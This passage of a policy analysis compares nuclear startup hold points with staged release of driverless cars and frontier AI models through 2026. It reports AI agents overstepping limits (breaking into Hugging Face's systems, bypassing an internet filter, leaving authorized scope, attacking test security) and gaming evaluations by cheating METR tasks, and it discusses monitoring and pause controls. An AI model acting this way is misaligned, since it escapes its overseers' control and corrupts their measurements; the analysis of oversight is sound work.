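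The first and last examples make a strong case for change, because leaving an irrelevant gas or an impossible inspection out of a criterion takes away no protection. The coating example is harder. The group suggested a range around the limit, but if the NRC accepts 99 instead of 100, a batch at 98.9 causes the same argument, and a limit is useful only if it is eventually enforced. Two grades of criteria, like those at boiling water reactors, might work better. A result slightly below 100 would call for a short evaluation, and only a result low enough to affect the safety analysis would block fuel loading.

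Vague wording also caused trouble. Southern Nuclear thought an ITAAC on barriers to unauthorized entry required it only to inspect how they were arranged. The NRC had meant the company to test whether the barriers worked, and it eventually did. Other ITAAC required tests under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow without giving values for them. Testing one set of valves that relieve pressure in the reactor system at full operating conditions would have severely disturbed the plant. In 1991, NRC staff had complained about the same kind of imprecision in GE's startup criteria.

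The group accepted much of the industry's advice but rejected a proposal that ITAAC should not repeat what regulations require. One purpose of ITAAC is to show that the finished plant meets the regulations, so an existing regulation does not justify leaving out the corresponding ITAAC.

It also recommended giving inspectors more freedom to choose what to inspect. The NRC had selected many ITAAC for inspection in advance, and its staff wasted time trying to catch them as the construction schedule changed. A flexible sample would let inspectors go where the important work was happening. But a sample chosen during construction is easier to adjust to suit the company or a shortage of staff. The NRC could limit this by deciding beforehand how much of each kind of work to inspect, while leaving the choice of items open.

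The group consisted of NRC staff assessing their own agency, and the outside comments it discussed came mostly from the company and the nuclear industry. Its conclusion that the NRC had protected the public without causing unnecessary delay is therefore not independent. The examples are more useful because readers can judge them for themselves, including whether nitrogen mattered.

### The rules of 2026

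The group had suggested fairly modest changes, but Executive Order 14300 called for much larger ones in May 2025. In the order, President Trump directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, issue the final rules within 18 months, and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He blamed the agency's caution for how few reactors companies had built.

Vogtle only partly supports that explanation. The many license amendments took effort, and some concerned matters as trivial as a bibliography. But the NRC did not cause the poor cable work, the change of contractors after Westinghouse's bankruptcy or the leaking pipes, and it took about a week to approve each finished reactor.

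Part 53 began with a 2019 law in which Congress asked for a system that would suit many kinds of reactor. Many requirements in Parts 50 and 52 were written for reactors cooled with ordinary water. Companies can choose Part 53 instead, in which case they derive more of their safety requirements from an analysis of their own design. Part 53 keeps the combined license and its acceptance criteria.

This should produce fewer irrelevant criteria, since nobody has to adapt a rule about boiling water to a reactor cooled with gas or molten salt. But the criteria also depend more on the applicant's analysis. If that analysis misses a type of failure, as Mitsubishi's flow model did for the San Onofre tubes, the criteria may miss it too. Startup tests then matter more, because they are the first chance to compare the analysis with a working reactor.

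The evaluation of plant changes is moving in a similar direction. In June 2026, the NRC endorsed an alternative to the eight 50.59 questions that relies more on estimates of risk. It could spare companies from evaluating changes that hardly matter, but it offers no more protection against a bad estimate than the eight questions do.

At the start of July 2026, the NRC proposed a broader revision of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described the 553-page document as possibly the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. Companies must follow the existing rules until the NRC adopts the proposal. Vogtle suggests a way to judge the final version. Removing the nitrogen requirement would save effort without reducing protection, but letting a company decide for itself whether its cables were far enough apart would remove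 the protection that mattered most in 2021.

The NRC completed a narrower rule on October 22, 2026. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports that applicants for commercial reactors can now use analyses and test data from demonstrations by the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of War (DOW), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the 2025 order, the NRC was to create a faster route for designs that these departments had already tested, and to focus on risks that would be new in commercial use instead of reviewing the old ones again.

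There is a good argument for this. A test in which a demonstration reactor loses its cooling pumps at full power and stays within its limits is better evidence than another calculation, and repeating it for each customer would add little. Part 52 already let later AP1000s rely on some tests from the first plants of that design.

A successful demonstration cannot show that workers at another site installed the cables correctly. It may also provide little evidence about how a larger version of the reactor, or one that has run for years, would behave. Applicants should therefore have to show how closely the demonstration matches the plant they want to build, and the plant still needs its own startup tests.

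Critics also worry about who judges the first test. The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power and can authorize some reactors itself. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had combined those two roles. The rule mainly avoids duplicate work if NRC staff may examine the department's measurements and question its conclusions. If they have to accept the conclusions, a commercial license could rest on the safety judgment of an agency that promotes nuclear power.

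The same concern applies to the NRC itself. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the agency's major rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the 2025 order would compromise the agency's independence. Supporters can fairly reply that elected officials should set general rules on how much risk is acceptable. That argument is weaker for deciding whether a particular plant has met its criteria, because the decision should not depend on whether a commissioner fears losing the job.

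The 2025 order also called for staff cuts as part of a reorganization, and critics worry about the experienced staff the NRC has lost. At Vogtle, inspectors spent nearly 30,000 hours directly checking ITAAC at two reactors of the same design. The working group expected the NRC to oversee several different designs under construction at once, which would make it harder to decide where to send staff. A company can take a new reactor from 5 percent power to full power by sending a one-sentence notice, so the agency needs enough inspectors who can tell whether the tests behind the notice were sound.

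## Staged release of AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Companies already expand some AI systems in release steps, each of which increases what the system may do or how widely it runs. A state agency must approve each step for driverless cars in California. Developers of large AI models mostly write their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

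The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permission for self-driving cars in three stages. A company first tests its cars with a trained driver in the seat, then without one. Finally it deploys them, meaning it runs them on public roads outside a test program. To charge passengers, it also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had passed all three stages when the commission voted on August 10, 2023 to let it and Waymo run robotaxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first and expand the service incrementally, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

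A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with an emergency vehicle that had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. Cruise's cars often encountered emergency vehicles, more than 168,000 times in seven months according to the company, though the collision was unusual.

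The cut was to last until the DMV finished its investigation and Cruise took "appropriate corrective actions", according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. The DMV cited no preset number of collisions as the trigger, and because the corrective actions only had to be "appropriate", it could decide when the cut ended. As with the NRC's letter at Seabrook, the restriction depended on the company's agreement.

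On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision, KQED reported later that month. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons for the suspension: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason matters for any staged system in which the company supplies most of the evidence, because a regulator cannot judge a stage from incomplete information.

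Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver, so the suspension moved it back to the first stage. The DMV told the company what it had to do to apply for reinstatement but set no date. Cruise then grounded its entire driverless fleet, as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

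### California's current rules

The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that also allow driverless heavy trucks on the state's roads, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The table shows how far a company must drive in autonomous mode before it can apply for each step. It leaves out low-speed vehicles, which have lower minimums.

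| Step | Most vehicles | Heavy commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver | 500,000 miles with a driver |
| Deploy without a driver | 50,000 more miles, without a driver | 500,000 more miles, without a driver |
| Make certain changes to an approved deployment | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

These figures measure the amount of testing, not how well the cars did. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95 percent confidence only that a car crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles. US drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

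The company must therefore also submit a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case must cover five areas, including cybersecurity and the safety of the AI. The DMV can consult outside experts, and it must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the DMV that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accidents or injuries.

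The rules set no maximum crash rate, but they do set precise time limits for responding to emergencies. Staff must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the company must direct its cars away from an area within two minutes of an official's message. It is easier to check whether staff answered a call in time than to choose an acceptable crash rate and measure it.

A company needs new approval for seven kinds of change:

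- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

This list is easier to apply than the eight questions in section 50.59 because nobody has to estimate whether a change makes an accident "more than minimally" likely. But it does not include fleet size or software updates, so a company could replace much of its driving software without a new approval if the car's speed, area and other listed conditions stayed the same.

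The 2026 rules also define partial restrictions like the one Cruise accepted in 2023. The DMV can order a company to run fewer cars, cover a smaller area, operate for shorter hours or put a driver back in the seat. To get a restriction lifted, the company must satisfy the DMV with data on how it has fixed the problem. If the company requests a hearing on an immediate restriction, the DMV must provide one within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice for an apparent traffic violation, and the company must answer the notice within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

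### Thresholds for frontier models

US law does not require a permit to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leading developers began publishing their own safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that three early frameworks all included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were too weak for the risks.

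A nuclear acceptance criterion is a requirement that has to be met before a plant can go further, such as a pump reaching its required flow. A model that reaches a capability threshold in these frameworks, by contrast, has become more dangerous, so its developer needs stronger safeguards before going further. The developer therefore also needs a second criterion for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough.

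Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. In May 2025, the company applied the third level to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, and relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

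A serious argument for this change is that less careful developers may take the lead if the most careful one stops alone. But a rival's progress does not affect whether Anthropic's own model is safe. A nuclear company that failed a Level 1 test could not use another plant's upcoming startup as a reason to raise power.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

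- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

These conditions are more definite than "dangerous", though people could still disagree about how many systems count as "many". Under the framework's 2025 edition, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

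Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pause development of a Critical model so that it could work out further protections. The company had thus specified when it would stop development but not exactly what would allow it to resume.

### The pauses of July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. The harm began during testing, so a hold point at release would have come too late. Engineers can test much of a nuclear plant before loading fuel, but a model already has its dangerous abilities when people test for them.

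OpenAI first paused workloads in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided one by one which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

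OpenAI does not cite a preset criterion for these first pauses, which were a response to an incident. It wrote many of the conditions for resuming while the work was stopped, including stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive an alert of the highest priority and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

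On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls and voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

This time the criterion existed beforehand, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had met that criterion. But some training and testing continued under the new controls. It is debatable whether this fulfilled the promise to pause development, since OpenAI also decided how much of the work had to stop.

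The company restarted its large training run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later it concluded that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI had earlier used a smaller hold inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI learned what to test for from the first stage of use, as reactor operators sometimes do from startup tests.

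### The limited release of Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, sets out the evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra. The model got a perfect score on a test of attacking known software flaws. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI then compared Astra's safeguards with those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in which attacking the surrounding security systems was a tempting shortcut. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

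These are large improvements, but *Path to Astra* gives no refusal rate that the model had to reach. At a 91.5 percent refusal rate, the model would fail to refuse 85 of every 1,000 such requests, and OpenAI would rely on other filters and monitoring to stop them. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, wording that leaves as much to judgment as "function properly" did in GE's startup criteria. The announcement also does not name the people who approved the release.

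OpenAI restricted the release by ability as well as by number of users. It planned to offer Astra widely with strict limits on hacking requests, while only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. More defenders would get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Fortune reported that OpenAI would not name the first organizations and planned to expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Outsiders would have trouble telling when Astra had met that condition.

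### A second pause and a withheld model

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, linked the pause to reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to a specific incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and put questions to an outside chatbot.

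OpenAI again made the decision itself. It said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, but gave no measurable condition. The September incident came less than a month after the company restarted its largest run under stronger network controls. This suggests that the August requirements were incomplete, or that OpenAI had not applied them everywhere.

The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It is unclear what result would have counted as a pass, or what would allow a later release.

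This is still the best example of a pre-release hold working at an AI company, because the developer had a finished product and a commercial reason to sell it. It also shows that success with one version may not carry over to the next. OpenAI had said on September 1 that Astra was much better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope, but the next version failed in this respect.

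### Safety cases before training

On September 28, OpenAI proposed moving a hold point earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behavior.

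卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, describes the proposed review. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

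The dissenting report could help catch an error like the one in San Onofre's flow model, but the reviewer would need enough time and data to check the main assumptions as well as the argument. The veto is useful only if someone is willing to use it, and at Seabrook none of the four managers who could have ordered a reactor trip did so.

Two other rules depend less on individual courage. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, would trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. OpenAI would also give auditors enough access to check its claims.

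OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would therefore add a hold before training but would not change who approves a release.

### Outside evaluators and voluntary promises

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) noted later that month that companies still had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

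Evaluators inside a company could see failed tests and internal disagreements that never reach a public report. NRC inspectors have similar access. They do not normally approve power increases, but their agency can order a shutdown. An AI company's evaluators would need comparable protection, such as a right to publish their objections, or the company could overrule them in private.

OpenAI has opposed giving the government that power over releases. InfoCom reported that the company's proposed international standards would not be a licensing system. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a June 2026 blog post by thezvi, quotes the company's view that the role of the US government's AI testing center should be to evaluate models and recommend protections, but "not to approve or block deployments". This would avoid the long waits that nuclear companies faced under the older licensing route.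 It would also leave the final decision to the developer, which loses money if a release is delayed.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

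California law has more force. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI wrote a governance framework to comply with it, separate from its Preparedness Framework. The news site TensorFeed reports that the Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires. So it is unclear whether the state could penalize OpenAI for breaking its promise to pause at the Critical threshold.

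OpenAI has since suggested that developers adopt common hold points. An AI-assisted news summary from December 2026, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, describes a series of limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Shared limits would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, which was the problem behind Anthropic's change in February. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass it.

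The table compares these arrangements with US nuclear practice:

| | Nuclear plants | Driverless cars in California | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Mostly measurable results, written before each test | Minimum test miles, a safety case and no "unreasonable risk" | Written capability thresholds, but few public pass marks for safeguards |
| Decision-maker | The NRC before fuel loading, then usually the company at each power hold | The DMV for each permit and for seven kinds of change | The developer |
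| Independence | NRC inspectors check a sample of the work and test results | DMV staff review the company's evidence and can consult outside experts | Mostly internal review, with promises of outside evaluators |
| Legal force | Binding licenses and regulations | Binding state regulations and permits | Mostly voluntary, with some duties under California law |
| Restart conditions | The company resolves the failure and often repeats the test; after serious events, the NRC must also agree | The DMV must be satisfied that the company has fixed the problem | The developer must be satisfied with its own new safeguards |

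## What could play the part of reactor power in AI deployment

A nuclear plant's owner can plan a whole startup as percentages of one quantity, reactor power. An AI developer has to decide what to raise at each step before it can plan a release in the same way. OpenAI limited Astra by ability and by group of users, while California's regulators count test miles and types of road.

### What makes power suitable

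Reactor power has five properties that make it easy to raise in steps:

- Operators can set it. They can choose 50 percent and hold the reactor there.
- Instruments measure it continuously and by independent means. Detectors count neutrons, and engineers check them against the heat that reaches the water.
- The hazard grows with it, because more power means more decay heat and more fission products.
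- Operators can cut it within seconds, although some decay heat remains.
- Results at one level mostly predict the next, so engineers can extrapolate to the next plateau before they go there.

The last property has exceptions, such as the resonance that broke the steam dryers at Quad Cities. So an AI equivalent of reactor power doesn't have to be perfect, but it should have most of these properties.

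Most developers' thresholds concern a model's capability, which developers find out by testing the model during or after training. They can't adjust it directly as an operator adjusts reactor power, so capability is more like the design of the reactor's core. Developers still need a quantity they can raise and lower while the model stays the same.

The table compares six candidates. The entries are judgments, and the reasons follow.

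| Candidate | Can the developer set it? | Can others measure it continuously? | Does the hazard grow with it? | Can the developer cut it quickly? | Do results predict the next level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly | Loosely | Not after training | Partly |
| Number of users or tasks | Yes, on its own servers | Partly | Yes, if users and tasks stay similar | Yes, on its own servers | Mostly, under the same condition |
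| Length of unsupervised task | Clock time only | Clock time only | Usually | Yes | Weakly |
| Number of agents running together | Yes, on its own servers | Partly | Yes, perhaps faster than the number | Yes, on its own servers | Weakly |
| Permissions | Yes | As a list, without a unit | Yes | Yes, for future actions | Weakly |
| Share of actions a person approves | Yes | Approvals, but not attention | It usually grows as the share falls | Yes, by requiring approval again | Weakly |

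### Training compute and the number of tasks

Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. A developer can set it in advance, but it is only loosely related to the hazard. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models improving at nearly twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. A fixed limit on compute could therefore allow more capable models each year.

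Training compute also stays the same however many people use the finished model. A developer can use it to set a hold before or during training, but can't adjust it during a release.

The number of tasks is a better candidate. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can count, limit and stop requests. If a share *p* of tasks fail, *N* tasks produce about *Np* failures. Without a limit, use can grow quickly with no one approving the increase. Anthropic reported in 2026 that on the code-hosting site GitHub, the share of projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

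New users may behave differently from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's programming agent, whose user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The longest stretches of unsupervised work became somewhat shorter over that period, and Anthropic thought the new users might be one reason. That change was harmless, but a later group could bring riskier work.

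A count also treats all users alike. One skilled attacker may be more dangerous than a million people who want help with spreadsheets.

### Length of task and number of agents

A developer can stop an agent after 30 minutes, but a time limit does not determine how much the agent does. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times faster, so in 30 minutes that model could produce as much as it normally would in 75.

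Averages are also misleading because they hide the longest turns. The median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A limit should apply to these long turns, because they give an agent more time to build on a mistake before anyone checks its work.

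An agent's success on some tasks of a given length is weak evidence that it will succeed on other tasks of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October 2026, the unaided success rate of agents helping its own researchers rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. But the agents succeeded in 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs and only 25 percent of assignments to write code for running models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

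By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and over 10 percent were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. If any two agents can pass each other a mistake, going from four agents to 16 raises the number of pairs that can do so from 6 to 120. Agents built on the same model may also share a weakness, like reactor safety channels that run the same program.

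Tests of one agent cannot reveal such effects. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that models in METR's original tests did not interact with other agents. Counting agents is also hard when a customer builds them. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests to its models belong to the same run of a customer's agent.

### Permissions and approvals

Permissions determine which tools and data an agent may use. They are the most direct way to limit the worst it can do, since an agent without email access cannot send a damaging email. A developer can also withdraw permissions quickly, though this does not undo earlier actions.

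But permissions have no common unit. It is unclear whether an agent that can read medical records has more or less permission than one that can spend $100. One partial measure is the share of actions that are irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million agent tool calls, Anthropic put this share at 0.8 percent, although it relied on Claude to classify the actions. New permissions also allow new kinds of action, and the earlier record is weak evidence about those.

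The share of actions that a person approves is easy to set. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so probably many of them were still watching.

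People were less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to notice. Among customers who built their own agents, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic argues that governments should not require approval of every action. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but its view is reasonable because more approvals can mean less protection. Suppose a reviewer who hurries through 100 actions catches 10 percent of the errors. A reviewer who checks only 20 of them, chosen at random, and catches 90 percent of the errors in those would find 18 percent of the total on average.

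### What autonomy scales add

Engineers have ranked automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. For AI agents, it adopts a scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define five levels by the user's role:

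| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

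Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and working environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

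However, the levels are only ranks, so Level 4 is not twice Level 2 in the way that 50 percent power is twice 25 percent. A Level 5 agent that can only use a calculator is also less dangerous than a Level 4 agent that can move money. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent if the user can approve its actions with a simple click.

The proposed test has another weakness. The agent first works alone, and testers add human help until it succeeds often enough. This measures the least help the agent needs, which reflects its capability more than the limits its developer has set.

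Other scales combine different things in one number. One in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) ranks the range of work and the degree of supervision together, from an agent that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight. A level is a convenient label for a release step, but the developer still has to specify permissions and numbers.

### Three readings for one model

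A developer could instead raise the difficulty of the tasks it gives an agent. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, an estimate of how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that a given model completes with a 50% success rate.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same testing software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

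| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. An instrument with readings this unreliable could not be used to hold a reactor at 50 percent power.

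Changing the test tasks also changes the estimates. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR updates its results only periodically and may skip a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

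The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent standard does not show whether a system is reliable. He is right about an agent that people depend on, but the lower standard matters more for misuse, because an attacker who fails can often try again.

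METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

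Time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, are much shorter in real work than in tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, at 80 percent success. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for unclear or impossible assignments, but an extrapolation from METR's tests at the same success rate was still 33 times higher.

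Outside measurement is also less independent than it looks. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic removed from the report on its research most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. These measurements can help reviewers at a hold point, but they are too uncertain and infrequent to serve as the quantity that a developer raises.

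### A worked release step

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle refunds. A person approves each refund and records any serious mistake, such as choosing the wrong customer. After 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake, the company wants to allow 10,000 more.

If the agent makes a serious mistake on a task with probability *p*, the chance that it completes 3,000 tasks without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001. After 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake, the company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 10 serious mistakes in the next 10,000 tasks.

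The true number may be much lower, but the clean record cannot show this. Even the limit of 10 depends on several assumptions:

- The tasks are independent. If the 3,000 refunds came in 100 batches of nearly identical cases, the evidence might be worth only 100 trials. The bound would rise to about 3 percent, or 300 mistakes in the next step.
- The next tasks resemble the earlier ones, and nobody changes the model, its tools or its instructions.
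- Reviewers notice every serious mistake. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 20.
- The company chose the number 3,000 beforehand and did not restart the count after a failure.

More generally, a record of *n* tasks without a serious failure is consistent with up to about 3*N*/*n* expected failures in the next *N* tasks. To keep this upper limit at one failure, each step can include at most a third as many tasks as all the previous steps combined. A company that started with 3,000 tasks and followed this rule would need about 24 steps, all without a serious failure, to reach a total of 3 million.

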